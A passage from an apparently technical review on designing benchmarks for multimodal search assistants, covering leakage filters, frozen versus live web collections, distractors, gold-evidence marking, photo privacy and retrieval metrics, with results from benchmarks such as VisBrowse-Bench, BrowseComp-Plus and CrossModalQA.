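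Zeng and colleagues also object that image search is too easy on these benchmarks, because searching with the whole photo often finds the same picture online, with a title that names the object. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in CRAG-MM by removing users' photos from the collection. For VDR-Bench, annotators cropped objects out of crowded photos, searched with each crop, and kept objects that a search with the whole photo would not easily identify. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simple question about each object, and a program lengthened it by following links in a knowledge graph. People then removed questions that a model could answer from text or memory.

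Models score low on the 2,000 resulting questions, partly because they don't search enough. With tools for cropping, image search and text search, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 16.2% correctly, GPT-5 19.2% and Qwen3-VL-235B 21.2%. When Zeng and colleagues prompted the models to keep cropping and checking, Gemini rose to 30.0%, GPT-5 to 26.6% and Qwen to 27.4%. Vision-DeepResearch-30B, a model trained for this kind of search, reached 37.8% on a smaller test set.

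### Adding tools one at a time

In VDR-Bench, once the system has named the object in the photo, it can do the rest by reading text. Zhang and colleagues wanted questions that require more images during the search, so each question in VisBrowse-Bench needs at least two pieces of visual evidence. They gave each model the question's image and tested it in three settings: without tools, with text search and web pages, and with image search, reverse image search and cropping added.

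| Model | No tools (%) | With text search (%) | With image tools too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.2 | 42.6 | 47.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 23.7 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 32.5 | 37.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 17.8 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.0 | 16.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5 | 17.2 | 20.7 |
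| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0 | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.1 | 11.2 | 14.2 |

OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a product with its own search tools, scored 41.1%.

Ten of the eleven models did best with all the tools, but most of the gains from the image tools are small. Gemini 3.0 Pro's gain of 1.7 points is three of the 169 questions. Kimi K2.5's gain of 19.5 points is much too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues link it to Kimi's frequent use of image search (18.9% of its tool calls). But Qwen3-VL-235B used image search for 42.7% of its calls and came last, so frequent use isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got nine fewer questions right with the image tools, and Zhang and colleagues say it could not use them correctly.

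Models can still answer some VisBrowse-Bench questions largely from memory. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 is shown a poster for *Iron Man*. It has to recognise an actor on the poster, find a film he made in 2023, and say who played the character dressed in black in a scene by a lake. Claude cropped the poster and, before searching, named the film, *Oppenheimer*, and both actors in the scene from memory. It still had to check which of the two characters wore black, but a guess would have been right half the time.

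*VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) identifies four weaknesses in earlier benchmarks, including VDR-Bench. Some questions don't depend on identifying anything in the image, some need only a short search, and some require looking at the image only once, with the rest of the work done in text. Others don't need the image at all. One, for example, asks when in April 2025 visitors could tour Coast Guard and Navy ships "in this area".

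They used models to generate 600 questions from photos and a knowledge graph, then applied several checks. One model tried to answer each question without the image, a second judged the attempt, and a third rewrote any question that gave too much away. They discarded any question that failed three rounds. They also removed each question's clues one at a time to see whether the answer could still be found.

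A separate check measures how much the image helps a model produce the right answer. If t is the answer, q the question and I the image, the score is

s = log p(t | q, I) − log p(t | q, masked I)

where p is the probability that a fixed model, Qwen3-VL-32B, gives to the answer. Questions that score 0.182 or less go to a person for review. Since e^0.182 is about 1.2, a question passes automatically if the image makes the right answer just over 20% more likely. An answer whose probability rises from 1% to 1.3% would pass, although the model would almost never give it either way. In the final set, 92.3% of questions are above the threshold, and the median of 0.770 means that the image roughly doubles the probability. He and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold applies to this particular model.

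Seven models averaged 8.8% accuracy without tools, 13.6% with text and image search, and 22.0% when cropping was added. The best model, SenseNova-MARS-32B, scored 26.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 25.8%. Three graduate students who had not helped build the benchmark averaged 79.5% with the same kinds of tools, so most of the questions are answerable.

Cropping helped far more here than in CRAG-MM, where it added 0.7 points to GPT-5's score. The photos are crowded, and the questions often concern small details, such as the logos on shipping containers in a port. But hardly anyone would ask these questions. They average 14.9 steps, and many require combining the answers to three or more smaller questions by arithmetic. In a sample of 320 failures, 16.9% came from combining those answers wrongly.

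The newest models in these comparisons date from early 2026. Current models search better and know more, so they may answer from memory some questions that passed the checks. Benchmark makers should repeat the checks whenever they add a much stronger model.

### Checking the text by program

Benchmark makers can also have a program search for each answer in the captions and other text that a system could find. Sokipriala Jonah and colleagues at Coventry University did this in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*. They used 1,000 pages from scientific papers in PubLayNet, 100 computer science papers from SPIQA, and 2,964 Wikipedia paragraphs from HotpotQA, which has no images. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick answered the questions, while other models wrote the questions and judged the answers.

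For PubLayNet, Jonah and colleagues made two sets of 35 questions about figures and tables. A model wrote one set from captions and the other from the images. The text-only system searched the pages' extracted text and passed the best three pieces to the model. The multimodal system added the picture that CLIP ranked first.

| | Questions written from captions | Questions written from images |
|---|---|---|
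| Answer found in the caption | 25 of 34 | 0 of 35 |
| Accuracy with text only | 0.143–0.200 | 0 |
| Accuracy with text and picture | 0.257–0.371 | 0.057–0.114 |
| Answer is a single table cell | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |

All four models scored zero with text alone, so text was not enough for the second set. Access to pictures helped only a little, with the models answering two to four of the 35 questions correctly (0.057 to 0.114). CLIP ranked the right picture first for only eight questions, and the models failed to read many of those pictures. GPT-4o, a more expensive model, got five right.

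Leaked answers explain only part of the difference between the two sets. Two-thirds of the answers in the second set are single table cells, which are easy to misread and hard to find with one embedding for the whole picture. The zero also depends on the text that Jonah and colleagues supplied, which included OCR of the tables. A better transcription might let a text-only system answer some of these questions, so a benchmark's makers have to repeat this check whenever they improve the text in the collection.

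Questions about SPIQA's figures had more leaks. The program found the answers to five of the 35 questions in captions and to four more in the text of the papers, leaving 26. Text-only systems still answered two or three of the 26, probably from memory, and systems with pictures answered between zero and two. The program can't detect what a model remembers, and it can miss an answer that the text words differently.

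Jonah and colleagues also measured how often models answered correctly when the search had missed some of the gold evidence. They used typed questions that need several pieces of text, and none about images. Accuracy in these cases was 0.35 and 0.71 on two kinds of HotpotQA question, 0.58 on SPIQA and 0 on PubLayNet. They suggest that models had learned much of the Wikipedia and SPIQA material in training. Some guesses may also have been right, especially on the HotpotQA questions that compare two things, where the 0.71 comes from only seven questions. The PubLayNet result is even less reliable, because the search missed evidence for only about three of its 30 questions, which leaves about a dozen answers from the four models. The high figures are still a good reason to base some questions on new or obscure documents.

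The study's other experiments tested whether a knowledge graph could aid search. Adding facts from the graph to the prompt gave no consistent benefit. Using the same graph to fetch up to two more passages raised the share of SPIQA questions with complete evidence from 0.50 to 0.72, and accuracy rose for every model. On the HotpotQA questions that require linking two articles, that share rose from 0.22 to 0.46, and accuracy rose by 0.17 on average.

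### A filter in four tests

Benchmark makers can combine these methods into a filter that runs on every draft question.

1. Give a model the typed question alone, without the photo or any search. If it answers correctly, remove the question from the main set.
2. Replace the photo with a short caption, still without search. If the model answers correctly, the question doesn't need a search, so remove it.
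3. Give the model the typed question and text search, but neither the photo nor the caption. If it answers correctly, the question doesn't need the picture, so remove it.
4. Give the model the photo and both kinds of search. If it still fails, ask a person to check whether the question is hard or faulty.

Suppose the makers start with 1,000 draft questions. The first test removes 180, including "Will this dryer work in Europe?" if the model guesses no. The second removes 140, including one asking when a famous tower was built, because a caption that names the tower lets the model recall the date. The third removes 210 whose wording leads a search engine to the answer, like the question about ships in April 2025. The fourth test sorts the remaining 470, and reviewers may discard a few more if they find errors.

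In the third test, the model doesn't receive the caption. If it did, the filter would remove every question that the text route handles well, and the finished benchmark would favour systems that search images directly.

A question can pass all four tests even when the photo alone answers it, for example if it asks for a voltage that is legible on the rating plate but missing from the caption. The makers can find these questions with an extra run that uses the photo and no search. They can label them and keep them among the 470, but leave them out when measuring how much search helps.

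Lucky guesses also distort the filter. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question gets at least three of five attempts right half the time, but all five only 3% of the time. Repeating the test helps less than these figures suggest, because a model tends to repeat its guess. A better method is to pair photos. The makers can ask the dryer question about a machine that runs only at 60 hertz and one that accepts both 50 and 60. A system that ignores the photo will give the same answer to both, so it can get only one right.

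The tests can be cheap to run. In Jonah and colleagues' study, 100 questions with a picture cost between 0.8 and 14 cents with the four smaller models. The strongest models cost far more, especially when they search many times, but they are also the most likely to know the answers already.

### What filtering does to the set

The filter can make the model that runs it look worse than its rivals. Suppose models A and B can each answer 300 of the 1,000 draft questions without search, and 200 of these are the same. If the makers filter with A alone, they remove its 300. On the other 700, A scores zero without search and B scores 14%, though they did equally well on the full set. Filtering with both models removes 400 drafts and restores the tie, but a third model, C, may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions. Filtering with several models from different companies and publishing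 which ones they were is safer.

A model that helps build a benchmark can also gain an advantage on it. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to check whether search results matched the cropped objects, so they may have lost objects that other models could match but Qwen couldn't. Qwen had the top score when models used the tools without extra prompting. The effect may be small, but Jonah and colleagues avoided it by leaving the models that wrote and judged the questions out of the comparison.

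A more basic objection is that people often ask easy questions. If a benchmark contains only questions that pass the filter, an assistant that searches for everything loses no points, although in practice it would be slow and sometimes wrong. On SimpleVQA, adding text search lowered Gemini's score by 2.4 points and Qwen3-VL-30B's by 8.0.

The benchmark's makers can answer this objection by keeping some of the 530 rejected questions as a separate, labelled group, after discarding those that the model answered by luck. They can run each assistant on this group with and without its search tools, counting how often it searches and how often a search turns a right answer into a wrong one. The hard and easy groups need separate scores because there are no published usage data for weighting them in a single average.

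## Building the collection and the search tool

After filtering the questions, benchmark builders can either let every system search the live web or give every system the same saved copy of web pages and images.

### Live web or frozen copy

Assistants search the live web, which includes news too recent for any saved copy. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used the live web for 204 questions that require connecting several pictures during a search. Its agents could search for pages and images by text, search with an image, read pages and crop pictures. Serper and SerpApi, two companies that sell search results to programmers, supplied the results. Because those results can change, anyone who repeats the test next year may credit the model for a higher score that came from a better search service.

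Differences in search tools can greatly distort a comparison between models. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 830 hard questions about text, saved a collection of 100,195 web documents, and tested each model with two search tools. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with an embedding model. OpenAI's older o3 answered 49.3% correctly with keyword search and 63.5% with the embedding model. GPT-5 scored higher when both models used the same tool, but o3 with embeddings scored higher than GPT-5 with keywords. If each company had used its own search tool, as happens on the live web, o3 could have looked like the better model.

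A frozen collection is worse than the live web for recent facts. In *Search-RSI*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a frozen collection, but agents trained on the live web scored higher on LiveVQA, a benchmark built partly from recent news. The best small live-web agent scored 83.1% and the *Search-RSI* agent 74.6%, although the two also had different tools and search budgets.

Skills learned on a copy of the web seem to carry over to the live web. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, trained an agent in a local environment because they considered the live web too unpredictable. The agent then worked with live Google Search without further training. This is encouraging, but a benchmark needs systems to rank in the same order on the copy as on the web.

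One compromise is to search the live web and save the results. *ModalSearcher* (2026) describes an agent whose developers stored tool results during training, which made web search somewhat more stable. For a benchmark, saved results let a team repeat its own run exactly. They don't help a new system that sends a new query, because no results were saved for that query.

A frozen copy can also be much larger than 100,000 documents. According to *CORE* (2026), Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues moved the BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a web collection that others had built for other purposes. The version used in *CORE* has 553 million documents. Few university groups could index that many pages as images, but 100,000 pictures of 300 kilobytes each need only about 30 gigabytes.

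For a general assistant, it makes sense to take the main scores from a frozen collection and add a separate, dated run on the live web for commercial products with their own search. The makers should publish the collection as well as a search tool. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tests agents that search the BrowseComp-Plus documents using terminal commands and no index, which would be impossible if Chen, Ma and colleagues had released only a search tool.

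### Checking that the evidence is there

If a frozen collection lacks a page that a question needs, a system can search perfectly and still fail. Lv and colleagues measured this problem in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for right answers and penalises it for wrong ones. They trained on questions that a program generated from a knowledge graph. When the program kept adding questions and the collection stayed the same, the collection lacked at least one piece of evidence for 29.0% of the new questions.

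One question shows a photo of a stadium and asks where the firm that designed it was founded. The agent has to recognise the Allianz Arena, look up its architects, Herzog & de Meuron, and find that the firm began in Basel. If the record naming the architects is missing, the right search returns nothing and the agent is still penalised. The agent trained this way guessed Munich, where the stadium stands.

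Lv and colleagues track the problem with a measure they call environment consistency:

consistency = questions whose evidence is all in the collection / all questions

It fell to 0.85 by the end of training. The other 15% of questions caused 41.0% of the penalties. The number of tool calls per question rose until step 80 of 200, then fell as the agents learned to search less. Adding the new questions did not improve accuracy, which averaged 58.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 58.9% for an agent trained on a fixed set of questions.

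Gaps in the collection distort benchmark scores even though no model is trained during the test. At a consistency of 0.85, the collection has evidence for only 85% of the questions, so a system that answers only from what it finds can't score above 85%. This gives an advantage to systems that guess from memory when the evidence is missing, since they can score higher.

Benchmark makers can drop questions with missing evidence or add the evidence. Lv and colleagues tried both in training, averaging 60.9% when they dropped the questions and 62.1% when they added the evidence. Dropping did slightly worse because the questions with missing evidence were often the ones with the longest chains and the rarest facts. Removing such questions from a benchmark would make it easier. Their full method reached 69.1%, mostly because it also chose new questions of suitable difficulty.

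Chen, Ma and colleagues began with the 1,266 questions of an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp, which has answers but no sources. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 failed to do this, and another 137 because at least one page could not be downloaded, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours highlighting the passage that supported each clue and searching for replacements where the support was weak. This left 830 questions, about two thirds of the original set. The hardest questions are probably missing, because the remaining ones are those whose evidence o3 or a student could find.

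Adding evidence takes more labour. For 38.2% of the knowledge questions in *MRMR*, an automated web search found no relevant page, so experts searched by hand and wrote a supporting document for each. *RIVO* (2026) adds 30,206 documents to the BrowseComp-Plus collection so that every question it keeps has a human-checked chain of evidence.

In *VisSearch-Bench*, annotators avoided most of this work by choosing public pages with reliable links between objects and pictures before writing the questions. That isn't possible with real users' questions, so the benchmark's makers will have to search for the evidence.

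The search tool can also leave out evidence that is in the collection. Chen, Ma and colleagues returned only the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each document, to save money. At that length, for 13.5% of the questions, the answer was no longer visible in any document. Wu, Nie and colleagues shrank pictures to at most 1,536 pixels on the longer side, which could make a rating plate in a wide photo of a shop illegible. Their agents could enlarge crops up to four times, but this helps only if the crop comes from the original file. Zhang and colleagues, who built *VisBrowse-Bench*, criticise two earlier benchmarks for relying on videos and special files that search tools can't open.

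A person should therefore try to answer each question using only its gold evidence, in exactly the form that the search tool returns.

### Choosing distractors

A collection that contains only useful pages makes search look easy. Chen, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, sent these to Google through SerpApi, and kept the results. The average question had about 76 distractors and six documents of evidence. These distractors are realistic, but nobody knows how each one is wrong, so it is hard to tell from a system's mistakes where it is weak.

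*TRIAD* (Wu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) sorts distractors by the requirement they violate. In one part of the benchmark, a request is a product photo plus one to three changes, such as "like this scarf, but blue and not patterned". Each request comes with 1,000 candidate products. The table gives the average number of distractors of each kind, with made-up scarf examples.

| What is wrong with the product | Clothing | Cars | Example |
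|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks a feature the user asked for | 4.5 | 3.7 | A plain green scarf |
| It has a feature the user ruled out | 2.4 | 2.6 | A blue scarf with stripes |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 | A green scarf with stripes |
| It changes something that should have stayed the same | 6.7 | 2.8 | A plain blue scarf of another brand |
| It only looks similar | 5.1 | 4.6 | A grey shawl |

Right answers average fewer than two per request, and nearly all the other candidates are random products.

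Because the distractors were sorted by kind, Wu, Ju and colleagues could compare how often each kind reached the top ten results, adjusting for the number of each. Products with a feature that the user had ruled out got there most often in 30 of 34 comparisons. A developer can see from this that the search handles "blue" but neglects "not patterned", which a single overall score would have hidden.

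They also rewrote the requests as conversations in which the user sometimes changes their mind, for example from orange to blue. The distractors then include orange products that meet all the other requirements. In 39 of 40 comparisons, search systems did worse on the conversations than on the same requests in a single message, and most of the loss came from conversations in which the user changed their mind.

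For the Seoul dryer, a similar set would include the European version of the same machine, a washer from the same range, and last year's model with the same front. These look-alikes test whether the system has found the right object. The set would also include near-miss pages to test whether the system has found the right fact, such as a page about the right dryer that gives its price but no electrical rating, and a page about power supplies in Japan.

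The number of distractors may matter less than their kind. Wu, Ju and colleagues enlarged the clothing pool from 1,000 products per request to about 13,000 and tested three models. The score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking all the right products near the top, fell by only about 0.03, and the models' ranking didn't change. They didn't test the models without the sorted distractors, so the comparison is incomplete. The added products were also mostly unrelated to the request, whereas a larger collection of dryers would contain more nearly identical products.

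Lv and colleagues scored 63.9% when they trained with the whole knowledge graph in the index, slightly better than when they added only the missing evidence. They still warn that indexing everything overwhelms the search with distractors. A large background collection is probably harmless, provided that the benchmark's makers publish its size and report scores for at least two sizes.

Some benchmarks skip the search and give the model a fixed mixture of passages and images. *MMDocRAG*, presented by Dong, Chang and colleagues in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering*, supplies either 15 quotations (ten passages and five images) or 20 (twelve and eight). An average of 2.7 are gold evidence. Every model gets the same mixture, so the test measures whether a model can pick out the useful items, regardless of which search tool its developers prefer.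 GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 score, 70.2%. F1 combines the share of chosen items that were right with the share of right items that the model chose. Two groups of annotators, each scored against the other's choices, reached about 90%.

Dong and colleagues chose distractors from the 20 quotations that a search tool ranked closest to the question or the answer. These distractors are difficult, but as with question filtering, a system built on the model that picked them will look worse than its rivals. Benchmark builders can avoid this by taking candidates from several tools, including keyword, caption and image search. They can also test each system with and without deliberately misleading images and compare the scores.

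### Marking the gold evidence

Benchmark builders can mark evidence by document, by page or by region of a page. Coarser marks take less work but are less useful. Chen, Ma and colleagues marked whole documents, which average over 5,000 words. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) points out that these marks can't be transferred directly to a search over shorter passages, because nobody recorded which passages of a document matter. Fine marks convert easily into coarse ones. If a bar in a chart on page 12 is marked as evidence, then page 12 and the report that contains it also count as evidence.

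Dong and colleagues marked both the page and the quotation, which can be a paragraph, a table or a figure. They stored every image as a picture, as text extracted by OCR, and as a description written by a model. This lets text-only and multimodal systems use the same evidence.

Chen, Ma and colleagues call a document "evidence" if it supports any step toward the answer and "gold" if it contains the final answer, even when the answer isn't stated outright. For a question about how many papers someone has published, an author's page listing seven papers counts as gold although the number seven never appears. Both kinds are needed for the answer, but benchmark builders should label them separately because a system that finds only the gold document may have skipped the reasoning.

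Unmarked evidence causes more trouble. Suppose the dryer's rating appears in the manual, on the manufacturer's website and in a stored photo of the rating plate, but the benchmark makers have marked only the manual. A system that finds the photo has the rating, yet its recall is no better than if it had found nothing. The system that searches images directly will be underrated most, because annotators usually look for evidence with typed queries. Benchmark makers should list the facts that each question needs and record every item that supplies each fact. Any one of the three sources would then count as evidence for the rating.

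With structured data, a rule can check for unmarked evidence. Wu, Ju and colleagues added a product to the pool as a distractor only if its recorded attributes did not match the request. This check depends on accurate attributes, so for clothing they had two models label the photos independently and discarded products on which the models disagreed, which cut 44,441 images to 13,345 products. People checked a sample of attributes from the clothing and car photos and judged 507 of 513 correct.

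Web pages and ordinary photos have no such attributes, so someone has to check whether each one is relevant. For *MRMR*, GPT-5 and human experts both judged whether each page supported the answer. Pages that both accepted became gold evidence, pages that both rejected became distractors, and the rest, between 30% and 60% depending on the subject, were discarded. Discarding them keeps doubtful pages from distorting the scores, but it also removes the partly relevant pages that make real searches difficult. *MRMR* also added thousands of documents from another collection without checking each one, and it acknowledges that a larger collection would be more likely to contain unmarked evidence.

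Search researchers usually deal with missing labels by pooling. The benchmark's builders run several very different search systems, combine their top results, and have people judge the unlabeled ones. They need to repeat this when a new kind of system appears, because it may find good evidence that the earlier ones missed.

### Keeping the user's photo out of the collection

Like the CRAG-MM team, Wu, Ju and colleagues left the user's own photo out when they enlarged their pool, which keeps an image search from finding the identical file. Benchmark builders can't remove photos from the live web, so a live test needs new photos that stay unpublished until the test is over.

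The collection may contain smaller, cropped or mirrored copies of a user's photo, or copies with a shop's logo added, so deleting the identical file isn't enough. Benchmark makers can use embeddings to find the stored pictures closest to each user photo, then have a person decide which to remove. They should remove copies of the same shot and shots taken seconds apart, but keep other photos of the same object, because the system needs those to identify objects by comparing pictures.

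Matching names can give away the answer, just as matching pixels can. Wu, Ju and colleagues noticed this in a simple matching task where each query included the name of the thing in the photo. A model's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first right result, so 1 is perfect) was 0.978 when the stored entries also included names, but 0.815 when they included only definitions. File names, captions and the location data that phones save inside photos can leak the answer in the same way, so benchmark makers should strip them from the user's photo and give stored pictures meaningless file names.

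### Rights, strangers and search services

If the benchmark only lists links to its pictures, some links will go dead and the coverage problem will return. A frozen copy avoids this, but unlike a list of links, it needs permission from the pictures' owners. The safest sources are photos that the makers take or commission, and pictures under licences that allow redistribution. For each file, the makers should record the source, photographer, licence and date. If an owner later asks for a picture to be removed, the makers can delete it, issue a new version of the collection and rerun the coverage check on the affected questions.

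Street and shop photos often include people who never agreed to take part. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, and a public collection of faces can be used for purposes other than research. Blurring faces and number plates has little effect on the benchmark because few questions depend on them. A benchmark can ask who plays the lead in the film on a poster, since the answer is public, but a system should not identify a passer-by. To test this, the benchmark can include some photos of paid volunteers with the question "Who is this?" and a polite refusal as the reference answer.

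Live search has become harder to obtain. On 11 August 2025, Microsoft retired its public Bing Search and Bing Custom Search APIs, which let other people's programs search for web pages and images. Developers had three months' notice (PPC Land, 2025). Microsoft suggested a replacement that feeds search results to a model, but a developer quoted by Neowin (2025) found in its terms that users can't see the raw results, which makes it useless for scoring a search. The retirement also affected Microsoft's own SharePoint, where people building pages would no longer be able to search the web for images (*SharePoint Pages*, 2026).

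Google is closing its equivalent, the Custom Search JSON API. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* gives current users until 1 January 2027 to leave. New search engines can cover only the sites their owners list, up to 50 domains, and anyone who wants to search the whole web has to apply. According to Schmalbach (2026), *Google's Custom Search API Has an Expiration Date*, the service returned web or image results for $5 per 1,000 queries. At that price, running GPT-5 through the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, at about 22 searches each, would have cost about $90. The new whole-web service has no public price. Heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* lists educational institutions and non-profit organisations among those most affected.

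A benchmark that depends on one company's search can stop working within months. Tests with live search are still worthwhile, but researchers should save the returned pages and images, along with the date and the name of the search service.

### Standing in for a user's own files

Assistants also search people's own photos, receipts and documents. Nobody can publish a real person's phone, so the makers need a substitute.

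The simplest lawful collection is a staged archive. The makers invent a household, hire people to play its members, and have them photograph meals, receipts, appliances and trips over several weeks, with written consent from everyone who appears. They add invented letters and openly licensed appliance manuals. A question might be "Is the dryer in my kitchen still under warranty?" Its gold evidence would be a photo of the machine, a crumpled receipt and one page of the manual.

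Staged archives are usually too tidy. Real ones contain twelve near-identical shots of the same cake, screenshots with no context and scans that are upside down, so the benchmark's makers should ask participants to leave such files in. Alternatively, volunteers could run the test on their own devices, writing questions about their own files and sending back only the scores. This is more realistic, but nobody else can check the answers, so it works better as a supplement to the staged archive than as a replacement.

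### Keeping answers current and some questions private

Benchmarks commonly keep answers from going out of date in two ways, and those in *ToolSmith* (2026) include an example of each. SimpleVQA asks questions with timeless answers, while LiveVQA draws on recent news, video platforms and academic papers. Timeless questions need little maintenance, but models tend to learn their answers in training. Recent questions test the search properly until the next generation of models has trained on the same material.

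A third option with a frozen collection is to ask about facts as of the date it was copied. A question about the price of a sofa is fair if the instructions give that date and the answer follows from a page in the collection. Without the date, a newer model may answer with a more recent price and be marked wrong, even if that price is current.

Keeping the test questions private helps prevent models from training on them, but a public collection can reveal the questions' subjects if its makers gathered the pages by searching for each question, as was done for BrowseComp-Plus. Developers could then generate practice questions on those subjects. Adding pages gathered for questions outside the test would make the subjects harder to identify. An independent collection like ClimbMix avoids the problem, but the benchmark's makers then have to check that it covers every question.

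Benchmark makers can also measure how much has leaked. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) includes a test in which the index contains no gold or evidence documents, only unhelpful ones. A system that still answers correctly is drawing on memory or guessing. Makers could run this test on each new generation of models and replace the questions that most models answer without evidence. They could also keep a fixed group of old questions so that scores from different years remain comparable.

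## Measuring the search separately from the answer

Once a benchmark's makers have marked the gold evidence, they can score an assistant's search and its answers separately. A single final score mixes the two. If c is the share of questions for which the search finds all the evidence, then

accuracy = c × (accuracy with complete evidence) + (1 − c) × (accuracy with incomplete evidence)

Suppose assistant A finds all the evidence for 90% of questions and answers 65% of those correctly. Assistant B finds all the evidence for only 60% but answers 90% of those correctly. Both get 15% of their remaining questions right through memory or luck. That figure is cautious, since Jonah and colleagues sometimes measured much higher accuracy with evidence missing. A scores 58.5 + 1.5 = 60%, and B scores 54 + 6 = 60%. A team that saw only these final scores wouldn't know that B needs a better search and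 A needs a better model. If both found all the evidence for 95% of questions, B's score would rise to about 86% and A's only to 62.5%.

### Counting what the search found

For one question, let G be the set of gold items and R the first k results. Three scores compare them:

hit at k = 1 if R contains at least one item of G, otherwise 0

recall at k = (number of items of G in R) / (number of items in G)

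complete at k = 1 if R contains every item of G, otherwise 0

Each score is then averaged over all the questions, and the average of the last one is the evidence completeness.

Suppose the dryer question has three gold items: the page with the machine's electrical rating, a page about the European supply, and the maker's page on use abroad. Of these, only the page about the European supply appears in the first five results. Hit at 5 is 1, recall at 5 is 1/3, and complete at 5 is 0. The hit is very weak evidence that the search identified the dryer, because that page would turn up for any question about appliances in Europe, whichever dryer was in the photo.

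Completeness cannot exceed recall, and recall cannot exceed the hit score. But two searches with the same recall can differ a lot in completeness. For example, suppose a benchmark has three questions with three gold items each. A search that finds one item for every question has a recall of 33% and a completeness of 0%. A search that finds all three items for one question and none for the other two has the same recall, but its completeness is 33%. If the questions need all their evidence, only the second search makes any of them answerable.

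A pipeline that passes five results to the model should report its scores at k = 5. Recall at 50 then shows how much it could gain from better reranking. An agent that searches repeatedly has no single ranked list, so the fairest method is to count everything its tools returned before it answered and report the number of items. Without that number, an agent that fetches 200 pages can look better than one that finds the right three straight away.

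### What happens when the search is perfect

An oracle test hands the model the gold evidence directly, so none of its errors can come from the search. *CrossModalQA*, from September 2026, combines oracle tests with search scores. It has 1,863 typed questions over 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 images, and the questions follow five kinds of path:

- Picture to text: the question describes how something looks and asks for a fact about it, such as which country a cathedral with two square towers is in.
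- Text to picture: the question identifies something by facts and asks how it looks, such as the colour of the cap in a portrait that a particular museum owns.
- Picture to text to picture: the question describes one thing, and the answer is visible in a picture of a related thing.
- Intersection: the question describes several things and asks what they share, such as an architectural style.
- Image set: the system has to check many pictures, for example to say which *Brassica* species have yellow flowers.

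A hop is one link in the network behind a question, such as from a picture to the building it shows, or from the building to its city. The number of hops a question needs is the distance from the answer to the farthest piece of evidence. The questions need 3.50 hops on average, and more than 40% need at least four.

The table gives exact-match scores in percent. An answer counts as a match only if it has every fact in the reference answer and no others. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, including those of M²RAG, a system that searches both articles and images. The last two columns give scores for M²RAG's search.

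| Path | Closed-book | Gold texts | Gold images | Both | M²RAG | Hit at 5 | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture to text | 20.2 | 75.7 | 30.9 | 77.3 | 11.7 | 70.2 | 36.9 |
| Text to picture | 29.8 | 31.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 17.8 | 85.1 | 49.0 |
| Picture to text to picture | 37.2 | 39.4 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 15.1 | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| Intersection | 21.7 | 81.1 | 43.5 | 82.9 | 19.7 | 59.1 | 23.4 |
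| Image set | 8.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 4.8 | 85.9 | 27.8 |
| All questions | 24.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 71.0 | 32.2 |

On exact match, M²RAG scored lower than GPT-4o did without search. Its hit score was 71.0%, but its recall was only 32.2%, so its first five results can have held complete evidence for at most 32.2% of the questions. Exact match overstates the gap, though. On F1, which gives partial credit for each correct fact, M²RAG scored 27.5% and GPT-4o without search scored 27.6%. The search seems to have produced more answers that were partly right or included extra facts, but about as much correct information overall.

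On the two paths that end in a picture, GPT-4o did better with the gold images alone than with the gold images and texts together. *CrossModalQA* attributes this to a shortcut, because the system is supposed to work out which portrait the question means, but the oracle test gives it the portrait. This explains why the model doesn't need the texts, but not why adding them lowered its score by 2.4 points on one path and 4.6 on the other, since it had the portrait either way. The extra articles probably distracted it.

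The score on image-set questions stayed at 29.2% even with all the evidence, so better search alone would not fix it. Strict scoring is part of the problem, since an answer that names four of five species gets zero. With partial credit, the score is 56.6%. Some reference answers may also be wrong because a model checked the questions, and it's hard to say how many without having a group of people take the same oracle test.

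*CrossModalQA* concludes that accurate retrieval matters more than a stronger model, but it compares perfect retrieval, which nobody has, with a small step between two models from 2024. Giving GPT-4o the gold evidence raised its score by 41.8 points, while replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o raised the score by 4.5 points closed-book and 7.3 with the evidence. The questions also contain no images, so the test leaves out matching a user's photo, the step where many of the errors on CRAG-MM began.

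An oracle test also gives the model cleaner input than a real search would. *MRAG-Suite* (2025) addresses this by testing three conditions: gold evidence alone, gold evidence mixed with distractors, and distractors alone. If a model does well on the gold evidence but badly on the mixture, its builders should send it fewer results or filter them more strictly. When the model gets only distractors, it should usually say that it doesn't know the answer.

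### Correct pictures, for models and for people

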